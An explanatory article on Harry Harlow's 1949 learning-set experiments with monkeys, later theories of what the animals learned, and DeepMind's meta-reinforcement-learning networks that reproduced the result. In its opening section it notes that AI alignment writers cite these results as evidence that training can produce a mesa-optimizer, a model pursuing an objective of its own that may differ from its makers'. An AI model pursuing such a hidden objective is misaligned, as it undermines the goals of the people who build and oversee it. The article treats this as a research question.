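# Harlow's 1949 learning-set experiments as a precedent for learned inner learning algorithms

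## What did Harlow's monkeys do, and why do AI researchers cite them?

In the 1940s, the American psychologist Harry Harlow ran a series of learning-set experiments on rhesus monkeys at the University of Wisconsin, and published the best-known one in 1949. He gave eight monkeys several hundred problems of the same kind. They solved the early problems slowly, by trial and error. By the end, they usually needed only one trial to learn which choice was rewarded, and chose correctly from then on. Harlow called this acquired ability to quickly solve new problems of a familiar kind a "learning set".

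AI researchers cite the result as an early case of "learning to learn", in which a slow learning process produces a second, faster one inside the learner. In 2016 and 2018, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reproduced the result with artificial neural networks. Writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have drawn a conclusion that goes far beyond monkeys looking for food under household objects. They take the network results as evidence that training can also produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches among options for those that score well on an objective of its own. That objective may differ from the one its makers trained it on.

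### Slow learning and fast learning

Someone who has played many card games learns a new one in a few hands. The years of play are outer learning, the slow process that changes a learner over many problems. Learning the new game is inner learning, which happens within one problem and which the outer learning has made possible.

Reward can drive both kinds of learning. In reinforcement learning, a learner becomes more likely to repeat choices that were rewarded and less likely to repeat those that were not, a principle that the psychologist Edward Thorndike drew from experiments on cats, dogs and chicks in the 1890s. Torsell and Barrett express it as a rule in *Learning How to Learn by Self-Tuning Reinforcement*. The learner keeps a number, called a propensity, for each option and picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the total. A reward adds to the propensity of the option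 just chosen, and a failure subtracts from it. If two options start at 1 each, the learner picks either with probability 1/2. A reward of 1 raises the chance of repeating the choice to 2/3, while a reward of 100 would raise it to 101/102, or about 99%.

The same learning rule can be slow or fast depending on its step size, so an outer process that enlarged the steps over many problems would turn a gradual learner into a nearly immediate one. Torsell and Barrett simulated such a learner, and its accuracy stayed on average within six percentage points of the monkeys' in every block of problems. They offer it as one way the monkeys might have come to learn faster, since Harlow's published averages don't show how any individual animal changed.

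In an artificial neural network, the two kinds of learning occur in different parts of the system. A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Its weights are the strengths of those connections, and its activations are temporary signals that change as the network runs. Outer learning changes the weights, through a very large number of small adjustments during training. If the network still improves in the course of a new problem after its weights are fixed, that improvement is inner learning and must come from changes in the activations. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a network by reward on many related tasks so that its activations come to carry out learning within each task.

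### The experiment

Harlow and his colleagues tested the monkeys in the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, which they had built themselves. They wanted to run different tests in a uniform way, according to the National Academies memoir of Harlow, and many other laboratories later adopted the device. Thomas (2019), in *Learning to Learn*, says its most important function was to keep the experimenter from accidentally giving the animal cues to the right answer. The monkey faced two food wells, each covered by an object. It pushed one object aside and took any food underneath.

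A single problem went as follows.

1. The experimenter chose two objects that were easy to tell apart and new to the monkey, say a handkerchief and a small pillow, and picked one of them to cover the food throughout the problem.
2. The experimenter set the objects down, one on the left and one on the right, and the monkey chose.
3. On the next trial the same object covered the food, but the left and right positions were drawn afresh, so a monkey that kept going to the side where it last found food would do no better than chance.
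4. After a fixed number of trials both objects went away, and the next problem began with a new pair.

Each monkey worked through 344 such problems, each with a different pair. According to Torsell and Barrett, the first 32 problems ran for 50 trials each, the next 200 for six and the last 112 for nine. Each monkey therefore completed 3,808 trials, 1,600 of them in the first 32 problems. The early problems were long enough for the animals to learn each answer by slow repetition, while the shorter later ones rewarded speed.

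The usual measure of a learning set is trial 2 accuracy, the share of correct choices on the second trial of a new problem. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports 52% for the first 8 problems, barely above chance, and over 90% for the last 112. Torsell and Barrett report 97% for the final problems. They add that some of the monkeys eventually solved 20 to 30 problems in a row with no errors after the first trial of each, when they had to guess.

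The monkeys got better at using the outcome of a single trial. Medin rejects two more mundane explanations for the improvement. The monkeys could not simply reuse an earlier solution, because a colour or shape that went with food in one problem might go with an empty well in the next. Nor were they just getting used to the equipment, because animals in experiments of this type normally get plenty of practice at moving objects and collecting food before the first problem begins.

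On the first trial of a new problem, a trained monkey chooses correctly only 50% of the time, however many problems it has practiced, because nothing about a new pair of objects indicates which one covers the food. Retellings of the experiment can wrongly have the monkeys choosing correctly at first sight. Harlow's own wording may have encouraged this mistake. In a forerunner of the study, published in 1944, he wrote that experienced monkeys solve later problems "in a single trial or less", meaning that a lucky first guess leaves no error to correct. Retellings can also wrongly describe performance after the first trial as perfect. The monkeys averaged 97% on the second trial, or about one wrong choice in every 33.

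### The best possible score

How good is 97%? A six-trial problem makes a convenient yardstick, because the best possible result is easy to work out.

A monkey following the rule that psychologists call win-stay, lose-shift repeats a choice that was rewarded and switches after one that was not. On trial 1 it guesses, with a half chance of being right. If it is right, it stays with that object and collects all six rewards, and if it is wrong, it switches to the other object and collects the remaining five. The average is (6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5 rewards out of six, or 91.7%. A monkey that guessed on every trial would average 3.

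No strategy can average more than 5.5 rewards on a six-trial problem. Before trial 1 the learner has no information about the pair, so any choice earns half a reward on average. Each of the other five trials can yield at most one reward, which makes the ceiling 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, and win-stay, lose-shift reaches it. For a problem of *n* trials the ceiling is *n* − 0.5, which is why Torsell and Barrett use 95% as the optimum in their ten-trial simulations. A monkey that chose correctly on 97% of trials 2 to 6 would average 5.35 rewards, so the trained animals had very little left to gain.

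Suppose a learner always repeats a rewarded choice but learns nothing from an empty well. It is right on trial 2 whenever its first guess was right, and half the time when its first guess was wrong, because it then guesses again. Its trial 2 accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, and Torsell and Barrett show that strengthening the reward cannot raise it any further. Harlow's monkeys scored far above that by the end, so they must have been learning from unrewarded choices as well as rewarded ones.

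This shows that the monkeys behaved almost exactly as if they were following a win-stay, lose-shift rule, but whether they had learned that rule is disputed. Thomas (2012), in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, points out that an animal can show a learning set without having learned any such rule.

### The reversal problems

Harlow also ran a version in which the correct object changed partway through. The monkey first learned which object of a pair covered the food, and then the experimenter moved the food to the other object. Harlow counted 112 of these reversals, which seem to have occurred in the last 112 of the 344 problems.

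A monkey following win-stay, lose-shift chooses wrongly on the first trial after the switch, because it stays with the object that was previously rewarded. After finding the well empty, it should shift and choose correctly on the second trial. Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *Going back to "basics"*, report that the monkeys reached almost 100% on trial 2 by the last reversals. They also did consistently better on reversals than on the original task, although reversal seems harder.

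Rivas-Blanco and colleagues suggest that the animals had generalized from one type of problem to the other. A simpler reason may also have contributed. Medin's review of later studies finds that well-trained monkeys usually do better after a wrong first choice than after a right one, and they nearly always choose wrong on the first trial of a reversal. The result still matters for the larger argument, because a monkey that had only learned to stick with whichever object was rewarded first would have kept choosing it after the food moved, whereas these monkeys adjusted.

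In further experiments, Harlow made the food's location depend on position, left or right, rather than on the object. The monkeys learned this too, and could even switch between the two types of problem. Young children given a task like the original one learned in the same way as the monkeys, but faster.

### What Harlow concluded

Harlow held that a monkey after this training "does not possess 344 or 456 specific habits, bonds, connections, or associations", but has a general ability to learn any problem of either type very easily. (The larger figure includes the 112 reversals.) He wrote that a learning set "delivers the animal from Thorndikian bondage". He was arguing against Thorndike's account of learning, in which an animal acquires one connection at a time between a situation and a response, and reward gradually strengthens each connection.

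Later evidence went against one part of that conclusion. Harlow doubted that his monkeys would score much above chance on the first trial of a repeated problem. Medin cites experiments in which monkeys remembered particular pairs almost perfectly for at least 24 hours after as few as six trials. In one study that Harlow co-wrote, the experimenters accidentally repeated 90 problems a month later, and young monkeys scored above chance on them. Monkeys can evidently have both the general ability and memories of particular problems. The AI argument depends on the general ability, and the trial 2 figures support it whatever the animals remembered, because remembering old pairs does not give the answer to a new one.

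### What was new in 1949

The idea of learning to learn was older than Harlow's experiments. Thomas traces it to the 1890s at the latest, under names such as "formal discipline" and "transfer of training". Formal discipline was the belief of educational theorists that study in one subject strengthens memory and learning in others. William James doubted it in 1890 after testing it on himself and four friends, and Thorndike and Robert Woodworth challenged it with further experiments in 1901. There was better evidence for a more modest version. In a 1937 study, for instance, people memorized lists of nonsense syllables more quickly as they went through 16 lists. Harlow's claim was similarly modest. He defined the learning that forms a set as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters", a definition that does not extend to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

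The anthropologist Gregory Bateson had already used the phrase "learns to learn" in 1942, in a commentary on a paper by Margaret Mead, and treated the phenomenon as commonplace in psychological laboratories. He called ordinary learning within one experiment "proto-learning" and the gradual increase in its speed over a series of similar experiments "deutero-learning". This is very nearly the distinction between inner and outer learning. Bateson also drew two graphs of the effect, though he had no data for either. One showed three learning curves, each steeper than the last, and the other plotted the score after ten trials against the number of experiments the subject had been through. Harlow's first two graphs of real results looked remarkably like them.

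Bateson wrote that experiments on deutero-learning were "likely to prove almost impossible", partly because it was unclear what would count as a series of similar experiments. Harlow solved that problem by using pairs of objects. Thomas (2017), in *"Learning to learn" in the 1940s*, gives Harlow full credit for showing that deutero-learning could be studied experimentally, but complains that psychologists have lionized him and largely overlooked Bateson. Harlow did not claim the idea as his own. When he presented the work in May 1948, as president of the Midwestern Psychological Association, he said that psychologists who worked with people had long believed in learning sets but had not investigated their nature.

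### Why the experiment suits AI research

The method is also probably why AI researchers cite the experiment. In each of Harlow's problems, one object of a pair is rewarded and the other is not, but the correct object changes from problem to problem. *Structure learning in action* says that the monkeys learned this structure over many problems, and then had only to find out which object was correct in each new one. An AI researcher testing whether a network has learned to learn also needs many problems with the same form but different content, and a score that separates using new information from recalling old answers. Trial 2 accuracy is such a score, and it has a known starting level of 50% and monkey data for comparison.

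With a network, a researcher can also fix the weights, present a new pair of objects and see whether accuracy still rises between trial 1 and trial 2. Harlow could not run this test because his monkeys' brains were free to change on every trial, including those on which he measured how fast they learned. He therefore could not separate the slow process from the fast one. The monkeys' behaviour could show that they had become quicker learners, but not that a distinct second process had formed inside them.

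## Did the monkeys acquire a learning algorithm or something simpler?

By the end of training, Harlow's monkeys chose almost exactly as the win-stay, lose-shift rule prescribes. Several different changes could have produced those choices. A monkey might have learned the rule itself, in a form it could apply to any pair of objects. It might have lost bad habits that interfered with an ability it already had. Or it might have continued to learn by ordinary reinforcement, but learned more from each trial or paid attention to the right things. Any of these changes would make the monkey a faster learner, but only learning the rule would give it a new learning algorithm rather than a better-tuned version of the old one.

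### Four theories of what changed

Harlow's own explanation, error-factor theory, was about unlearning. He assumed that the correct response is available to the monkey from the start but has to compete with inappropriate ones, and that training suppresses the competitors. He had noticed that the monkeys' mistakes were not random, and he sorted them into four kinds:

- Stimulus perseveration: the monkey keeps choosing the wrong object, because it likes that object or avoids the other one.
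- Differential cue: if the correct object starts on the left, the monkey cannot tell whether the food goes with the object or with the left side, and it makes a mistake when the object first changes sides.
- Position preference: the monkey keeps choosing the left well, or the right, wherever the correct object is.
- Response shift: the monkey finds food under one object and then tries the other, which Harlow put down to a tendency to explore.

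Medin complains that Harlow never stated the theory's assumptions precisely, so it is hard to say what would count against it. The errors also don't disappear entirely. In a 1953 study, monkeys made fewer and fewer mistakes when the correct object first changed sides, but the ratio of these mistakes to those on comparable trials without a change didn't fall, and may have risen.

Marvin Levine, a student of Harlow's, thought that monkeys learn whole patterns of response, such as "always choose the left", which he called hypotheses. Reward strengthens a hypothesis much as Thorndike thought it strengthened a single response. Over many problems, a monkey that always chooses the left finds food half the time, and so does one that always prefers shiny objects. A monkey that applies win-stay, lose-shift to the objects finds food on every trial after the first. That hypothesis therefore grows stronger,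 while the others, which are rewarded only half the time, gradually disappear.

Levine's model also provides a way to measure the hypotheses. Each one produces its own pattern of choices over the first three trials of a problem, so the frequencies of the patterns indicate how often an animal was using each hypothesis. Hunter and Kamil, in *Object-discrimination learning set and hypothesis behavior in the northern bluejay*, applied the method to four blue jays over 700 problems. These are some of their estimates of how often the birds used each pattern:

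| Pattern | Problems 1–233 | Problems 234–466 | Problems 467–700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift by object | 25% | 48% | 54% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift by position | 7% | 12% | 2% |
| Preference for one object | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| Random responding | 27% | 8% | 8% |

The correct pattern grew stronger while the others weakened, as Levine's theory requires. Hunter and Kamil suggest that the birds may at first have applied win-stay, lose-shift to positions as well as objects, and then stopped applying it to positions because that brought a reward only half the time. If so, the birds had something like a rule that they could apply to different features. The estimates for position are small, though, and come from only four birds.

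Frank Restle's theory, published in 1958, is the most abstract of the four. He divided the available cues into those valid in every problem, those valid only within one problem, and those never valid. The handkerchief is a valid cue while it covers the food, but it doesn't predict where the food will be in the next pair. The left side is never valid. A cue that works in every problem has to be abstract, such as "the object that had food under it last time". On Restle's account, the monkey learns to use the abstract cues and ignore everything else, including the particular objects. His equations fit the learning curves of earlier studies, both within problems and across them.

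Medin's own feedback theory explains learning sets without an abstract rule. On each trial the monkey scans four cues (the two objects and the two positions), anticipates some amount of reward from each, and responds to the one with the highest expected reward. Food raises the expectation attached to the chosen cue, and an empty well lowers it. New objects resemble earlier ones that covered food, so some expectation carries over to both members of a new pair. This doesn't favor either object, but it narrows the monkey's attention to the two objects, and a small difference in expectation between them after trial 1 is then enough to determine the choice. Medin suggests that training changes the monkey's expectations more than its way of learning. His computer simulation produced typical learning curves and errors much like those of real monkeys.

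### Reinforcement that tunes itself

Torsell and Barrett's model also uses no abstract rule. Their simulated learner first picks whether to attend to objects or positions, and then picks an object or a side. Its propensities for objects and sides reset to 1 with each new problem, while its propensities for attending to objects or positions carry over. At the start, food adds 1 to the propensity for the chosen option and an empty well subtracts 0.25. In the simplest version, both amounts grow by 0.0004 after every trial.

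Over the 3,808 trials of Harlow's experiment, such tiny increases raise the trial 2 accuracy of a learner that already attends only to objects from 62% to 89%. On the first problem, the learner repeats a correct first choice with probability 2/3 and corrects a wrong one with probability 1/1.75, or 57%. By the end of the experiment, food adds about 2.5, so the learner repeats a correct choice with probability 3.5/4.5, or 78%. An empty well subtracts about 1.8, which is more than the object's whole starting propensity, so the learner almost always switches after a wrong choice.

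That is still short of the monkeys' 97%, but the learner resembles them in another respect. Well-trained monkeys do better after a wrong first choice than after a right one, but Medin reports that the opposite is true early in training. Torsell and Barrett's learner shows the same reversal without any change in the kind of learning it does. Medin's simulation also reproduced the reversal.

The increases in this version happen automatically, so Torsell and Barrett built a second version in which they depend on results. When the learner makes the same choice twice in a row and the first succeeds, it will learn more from future successes if the second also succeeds, and less if the second fails. When the first fails, it will learn more from future failures if the second also fails, and less if the second succeeds. Each adjustment is only 2%. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 ten-trial problems, the learner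 averaged 92.9% correct on the last hundred problems, close to the 95% ceiling. In 47 runs it stayed below 90%, nearly always because it had come to attend to position, which left it doing no better than chance.

So reinforcement can tune itself into something very close to win-stay, lose-shift. It is unclear whether the monkeys learned this way. Torsell and Barrett found that multiplying the step sizes by a constant fits Harlow's averages about as well as adding one, and they accept that his data cannot distinguish the two. Self-tuning also doesn't always help. In the simulations in *Flexible learning in complex worlds*, learners with adjustable learning rates did no better than learners with fixed ones across four successive pairs of stimuli, although the flexibility did help with reversals. However, these simulations used a different adjustment rule and far fewer pairs than Harlow's 344.

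### What a reward tells a monkey

A more direct test is to change which object is correct after a given outcome on trial 1. In a series of experiments that Medin reviews, monkeys faced two-trial problems with one of four solutions: win-stay, win-shift, lose-stay or lose-shift. A monkey in the win-shift group always found food on trial 1 and had to choose the other object on trial 2 to get food again.

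Monkeys learned all four rules, though win-stay was by far the hardest, and in a few experiments they never learned it. If reward simply strengthened the choice that led to it, win-stay should have been the easiest rule and win-shift nearly impossible. Torsell and Barrett's learner could not acquire win-shift at all, because food can only increase its propensity to pick the chosen object again. Their model may describe how monkeys learned Harlow's problems, but it can't fully explain how monkeys form learning sets.

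Levine's and Restle's theories do better because in them food is a signal that can mean "stay" or "shift". Medin's theory also allows for win-shift, since a monkey can come to expect nothing from an object that has just covered food. Other experiments support the idea that food is a signal, since monkeys did at least as well when a marble marked the correct object on trial 1 as when food did.

None of this explains why win-stay is so hard. Harlow blamed response-shift errors on a tendency to explore, which would also make win-stay difficult. Medin also suspects an attraction to novelty, but he concludes that there is no clear explanation. The difficulty may be limited to two-trial problems. On six-trial problems that continued to reward staying with the correct object, monkeys did better with win-stay and lose-shift than with the opposite rules.

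Work on rats suggests that "win-stay, lose-shift" may combine two separate tendencies. In *Win-stay and win-shift lever-press strategies in an appetitively reinforced task for rats*, the animals learned both lose rules faster and better than either win rule. Most of the rats in *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* shifted after losses from the earliest sessions, but acquired win-stay only with training. In the maze and lever tasks that *Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution* analyses, animals tended to shift after losses on the relevant feature before they learned the full rule. If monkeys are similar, some of what looks like a newly learned algorithm may have been present before training.

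*Structure learning in action* credits Harlow's animals with the abstract rule that one object in a pair brings a reward and the other does not. An animal that knows this rule should be able to infer whether the object it did not choose is the rewarded one. Medin reports that Lockhart, Parks and Davenport tested this in 1963 with experienced pigtail monkeys by replacing one of the two objects after trial 1. The monkeys were right on 85% of second trials when the experimenters replaced the unchosen object, but performed at chance when they replaced the chosen one, even though the outcome of trial 1 was enough to determine the correct choice. The monkeys had apparently learned to approach or avoid the object they had just chosen, and had inferred nothing about the other. Animals in a later study did learn to use the unchosen object when it was the correct one, but much more slowly.

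### Transfer to other problems

Win-stay, lose-shift solves reversal problems as well as ordinary ones, apart from the unavoidable mistake when the food moves. So a monkey that had learned it as a general rule should need little or no extra practice to switch between the two types.

Chimpanzees behaved this way. In experiments by Schusterman in the 1960s, they practiced repeated reversals and then solved new ordinary problems efficiently from the second trial on. Monkeys usually did not. Training on reversals helped stumptail and Philippine monkeys much less than chimpanzees. Practice with ordinary problems made reversals easier for several primate species, but the transfer was far from perfect. Medin concludes that the monkeys were doing something other than simply applying win-stay, lose-shift in both settings. He adds that an empty well after a run of successes may act as a special sign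 of a reversal, which monkeys have no chance to learn from ordinary problems.

If monkeys depend on resemblances between new objects and old ones, as Medin proposes, they should benefit from seeing many different objects. Riopelle and Moon tested this in 1968 with stumptail monkeys. One group got ten new problems a day, while two others got three new problems and seven repeated ones. When all three groups moved on to entirely new objects, the group that had seen the most variety did best. In an earlier study, 2,000 trials on six pairs had given monkeys no advantage in later learning-set training.

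In 1955, Riopelle trained five monkeys on 216 problems using only four objects, paired in every possible way, with each object correct in half of the arrangements. The monkeys then immediately performed very well on new objects. Each had already learned ten other problems, so their experience was somewhat more varied than the four objects suggest. Still, the result suggests that a monkey can learn to rely on the latest outcome without seeing hundreds of objects, perhaps if the old answers keep becoming wrong. Changing answers can't be the whole explanation, because one group in a 1968 experiment also had answers that kept changing on its repeated problems, and it still did worse than the monkeys that saw only new problems.

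### What the monkeys remembered

Harlow expected his trained monkeys to have kept a general ability but forgotten the answers to particular problems. Restle's theory requires much the same, because in it, monkeys learn to ignore cues that are valid in only one problem. Medin regards the evidence on memory as a serious difficulty for Restle's theory.

In a 1959 study, four monkeys were about 90% correct on 72 pairs of objects after gaps of 30 to 210 days. But they were new to experiments and had trained extensively on those pairs, so the result is better evidence of what monkeys can remember than of how a learning set affects memory. Schrier and Stollnitz ran a better test with monkeys that already had a learning set. The last problem of each day reused an earlier pair from the same day, with the correct object switched. Monkeys that had forgotten the earlier problem would have scored 50%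 on the first trial. The monkeys scored 17%, so they remembered the old answer and followed it.

Memory within a single problem changed with training in a way that none of the four theories emphasizes. Kamil and Mauldin (1975), in *Intraproblem retention during learning-set acquisition in bluejays*, gave four untrained jays 288 problems and inserted delays of up to five minutes between trials. During the first 96 problems, delays made almost no difference to the birds' accuracy. Later, when they were solving problems faster, their accuracy dropped steeply as the delay grew. Even after five correct choices in a row, the trained birds did worse following a five-minute delay than they had as beginners.

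Kamil and Mauldin propose that a trained bird relies on a short-lived memory of the previous trial. The bird approaches the object it chose if it remembers finding food there, and avoids it if it remembers an empty well. Once the memory fades, the bird has little basis for choosing. Follow-up experiments made it unlikely that the change came from confusion with recent problems or from the number of trials per problem. Kamil and Mauldin also cite a study, co-written by Harlow, in which rhesus monkeys became more forgetful within problems late in training.

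Hassett (2015), in *Change in the relative contributions of habit and working memory*, found a similar change in rhesus monkeys that practiced reversals on a touchscreen. At first, the monkeys did equally well whether they had waited one second or 30 since the last trial. After dozens of reversals, they did much better after the short wait. Hassett concludes that they had shifted from relying on habit, which builds up slowly and lasts, to relying on working memory, which holds a little information for a short time. A programming mistake had given some monkeys extra practice with one-second waits, but both the skill and its dependence on short waits carried over to a new pair of images.

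These delay experiments are the best evidence that training produced a different way of learning rather than just speeding up the old one. In Torsell and Barrett's model, propensities don't fade with time, and larger learning steps would leave a stronger preference for the correct object, which should survive a pause at least as well as a weak one. What the animals hold in memory is less clear. In *Prospective memory in the formation of learning sets by rhesus monkeys*, Murray and Gaffan (2006) tested whether a monkey decides on its next choice in advance and remembers the decision.

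Some trained animals forget an answer in minutes while others remember one for a day, perhaps partly because animals prefer some objects to others. A monkey that has forgotten the answer will still be right if it prefers the correct object. An unpublished study by Bessemer, which Medin cites, found that experienced monkeys did worse after 24 hours only on problems in which their first choice had been wrong. Similarly, after a five-minute delay, the jays were right 67% of the time if their first choice had been correct and 48% if it had not. Preference may therefore partly explain some of the impressive figures for long-term memory, although it would not by itself produce the 17% that Schrier and Stollnitz found.

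### Rats, jays and other species

For a while, psychologists hoped to use learning sets as a scale of animal intelligence. According to Thomas, John Warren published a comparison of six species in 1965. A rhesus monkey did best, with 85% correct on trial 2 after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel tied for last with 60% after 1,800. By 1970, a similar chart by William Hodos covered 16 species, from a child with a perfect score after 100 problems down to the tree shrew, which was still at 50% after 1,000.

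Warren himself abandoned the approach in 1974. Primates see much better than most other mammals, and nearly all the tests required the animal to tell objects apart by sight, so a low score might reflect poor eyesight as easily as poor learning.

Rats do far better with smells. In a 1998 experiment by Bailey and Thomas, three rats had to find the ball with the odd scent among three scented ping-pong balls. In problems 16 to 30, they averaged 87% correct on trial 2, when guessing would have given 33%, so they had become fast at learning each new answer. But they had not learned the general idea of choosing the odd one out, because they were still at chance on the first trial of each problem, where that idea would have given them the answer.

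Closely related species can also differ widely. In *Learning set performance in the bluejay and the crow*, blue jays reached 72% correct on trial 2, roughly the level of squirrel monkeys and marmosets, while crows showed little or no learning set. The crows made many errors because they preferred a particular position or object. This result does not justify concluding that crows are less intelligent than jays, and a species' failure in one version of the task is likewise poor evidence that it cannot learn to learn.

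### In what sense a learning algorithm?

If a learning algorithm is any reliable procedure for using the outcome of one trial to make a better choice on the next, the monkeys clearly had one by the end, and it worked on objects they had never seen. The delay experiments support the somewhat stronger claim that slow training shifts control to a fast process that relies on temporary memory. This is close to the distinction between outer and inner learning, though the evidence comes from jays and monkeys in later studies, not from Harlow's original eight monkeys. The development of young monkeys also hints that forming learning sets is a separate ability from learning a single problem. Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960), in *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, found that infants' ability to learn a first problem levelled off at about 150 days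 of age, while their learning sets were still below the adult level at 360 days.

There is much less support for the idea that Harlow's training gave monkeys an abstract rule they could apply wherever it was useful. Their transfer to reversals was incomplete, and experienced monkeys failed to draw a simple inference about the object they had not chosen. Monkeys can make such inferences after other training. In *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories*, two macaques learned which of eight images predicted a reward, and occasionally all the outcomes switched at once. After extensive practice, the macaques usually needed only one mistake to respond correctly to the other seven images. An animal applying win-stay, lose-shift to each image separately would have made a mistake on every one. Harlow's problems never required such an inference, because a monkey could get a nearly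 perfect score just by returning to an object that had covered food and avoiding one that had not.

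## How did neural networks reproduce the result?

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that the neural networks of the day needed far more practice than people do. One system, for example, had played each of its Atari video games for about 924 hours. They discuss "learning-to-learn" as one remedy and cite Harlow's 1949 paper as the origin of the term, though Bateson had used it earlier. They don't describe Harlow's monkey experiments in that passage.

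Lake and colleagues describe learning to learn as one way people acquire the prior knowledge that lets them draw large conclusions from little data. For example, after studying about 150 characters from five alphabets, their handwriting program could recognize a new character from a single example about as well as a person. It had learned which pen strokes make up characters and how much two versions of the same character usually differ. A single example can't show how much versions differ, so the program had to learn this from earlier characters. The best neural networks with the same preparation made errors 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

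This program carries over knowledge about characters, but its programmers wrote the procedure that applies the knowledge. DeepMind wanted a network to learn the procedure as well. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, cites the criticism by Lake's group as a direct challenge and offers meta-RL as a way to meet it.

The two senses of learning to learn overlap. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (2024) points to a formal connection between meta-RL and Bayesian inference, in which training gives the network a "prior" over tasks. A network trained on Harlow's problems would start each new problem with a prior that exactly one of the two objects is rewarded, but its weights would also have to contain a method for finding out which one.

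### Learning with frozen weights

In the simplest demonstration, Wang and colleagues trained and tested a network on a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities.

1. They drew a payout probability for each lever at random and let a recurrent network play 100 trials. A recurrent network feeds its activations from each step into the next, so traces of earlier events can persist.
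2. Before each choice, the network received its last choice, the reward that followed and the number of the trial.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm used the same rewards to adjust the weights, so that the network would collect more over the whole 100 trials.
4. They reset the activations, drew new probabilities and started again, for 20,000 rounds in all.
5. They set the learning rate to zero, which froze the weights, and tested the network on 300 new pairs of levers.

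In the test, the network tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one. Its weights were frozen, so this was purely inner learning, which Harlow could not isolate in his monkeys. When the network did not receive its rewards as an input, it performed at chance, even though rewards still drove its training.

The trained networks lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods that people had designed for such problems, but more than Gittins indices, the optimal method. These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations, though Wang and colleagues chose the five on different test rounds from the ones they reported.

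The inner learning algorithm also adapted to the kind of problem the network had practiced. Some networks trained on pairs of levers whose payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a good left lever meant a bad right one. These networks used this relationship to find the better lever sooner, but the same training made them worse on levers with independent payout probabilities.

A version with 11 levers and five trials per round required a cleverer strategy. Nine levers gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5. The last lever gave at most 1, but the exact amount indicated which lever gave 5. Choosing one of the ten ordinary levers at random yields 1.4 on average, while the informative lever yields only 0.55. The trained network still chose the informative lever first, then received 5 on each of the remaining four trials, for an average total of 20.55.

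The network's weights did not change, and its activations carried out a different kind of learning from the one that had trained it. This goes beyond the self-tuning reinforcement that might explain Harlow's averages, in which the learner keeps one learning rule and takes larger steps. The process in the activations can fairly be called a learned learning algorithm, though whether it is also a mesa-optimizer is a separate question.

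### Three conditions

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, name three conditions that they consider jointly sufficient for this effect:

- The learner is a recurrent network, and its inputs include information about its recent actions and rewards.
- A reinforcement learning procedure adjusts its weights.
- It faces a series of related tasks rather than a single one.

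Training can produce the inner algorithm without anyone programming it or rewarding the network for having one. A network trained to maximize reward on unfamiliar levers gets more if its activations keep track of which choices have been rewarded so far, so training favors weights that produce this tracking. Harlow's procedure clearly meets the condition about tasks.

### Harlow's task on a screen

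DeepMind's version of the experiment replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. On each trial, the network first had to center its view on a small cross and hold it there. Two photographs then appeared, one on each side, and the network chose one by turning until it was in the center of view. One photograph in each pair always brought a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1. Harlow's monkeys had found only an empty well when they chose wrongly. The photographs' positions varied at random from trial to trial. The 2016 version gave the network ten trials with each pair, and the 2018 version gave it six, as in most of Harlow's problems.

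After training, successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose correctly almost every time from the second trial on. A blog post by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), which has the same title as the paper, describes the test images as "entirely new", and the paper's methods confirm that training used one set of 1,000 photographs and the test used another 1,000. The researchers froze all the weights for the test, including those in the part of the network that processed images. Even a familiar photograph would not have revealed the answer, because the rewarded photograph in each pair was chosen at random.

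In the 2018 simulation, only 14 of 50 networks (28%) reached top performance. In 2016, 26% did so with one recurrent layer and 43% with two. The learning curves that Wang and colleagues print beside Harlow's are averages of the 14 successful networks. They start when each network rose above chance and are divided into stages by performance, regardless of how long each stage took, whereas Harlow's curves follow fixed blocks of problems. The resemblance is therefore good evidence that a trained network can learn a new pair as monkeys do, but no evidence that it acquires this ability at a similar pace.

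The networks took far more training than the monkeys. Training ran for about 100,000 pairs on each of 32 parallel copies of the task, or about 3.2 million pairs in total, compared with 344 for each monkey. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the networks had to learn to see and to keep facing the screen, while the monkeys could already see and had experience of handling objects. These extra demands may also explain why some of the 36 unsuccessful networks failed.

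All 50 networks met the three conditions, but most did not fully achieve one-trial learning in this task. The conditions are therefore "sufficient" only in the loose sense that they can produce it. According to a note on statistics in the same paper, all networks could be trained to full performance, but that is not true of this simulation.

To check whether the successful networks were using a simpler trick, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on a variant in which the unrewarded photograph changed on every trial, and it did just as well. But from the second trial on, the rewarded photograph was the only one the network had seen before, so the network could have chosen whichever photograph looked familiar and ignored the rewards.

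The 2016 paper mentions a harder variant that removes the shortcut. In each problem, one photograph appeared on every trial, paired with a new one each time. It was the correct choice in some problems and the wrong one in others. The same type of network solved this too. To be right on the second trial of every problem, it had to draw a conclusion about a photograph it had not chosen, which experienced pigtail monkeys failed to do in the 1963 experiment. Unlike the monkeys, however, the network had trained on problems that required this inference.

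### Dopamine as the teacher

A trained monkey might remember the last outcome through ongoing brain activity, as the network does, or through quick changes to its synapses, the connections between neurons that correspond to a network's weights. Nobody froze the monkeys' synapses, so it is impossible to tell from their behaviour alone which mechanism they used. The delay experiments with jays and macaques suggest that this memory is temporary, but short-lived changes in synapses could fade in the same way.

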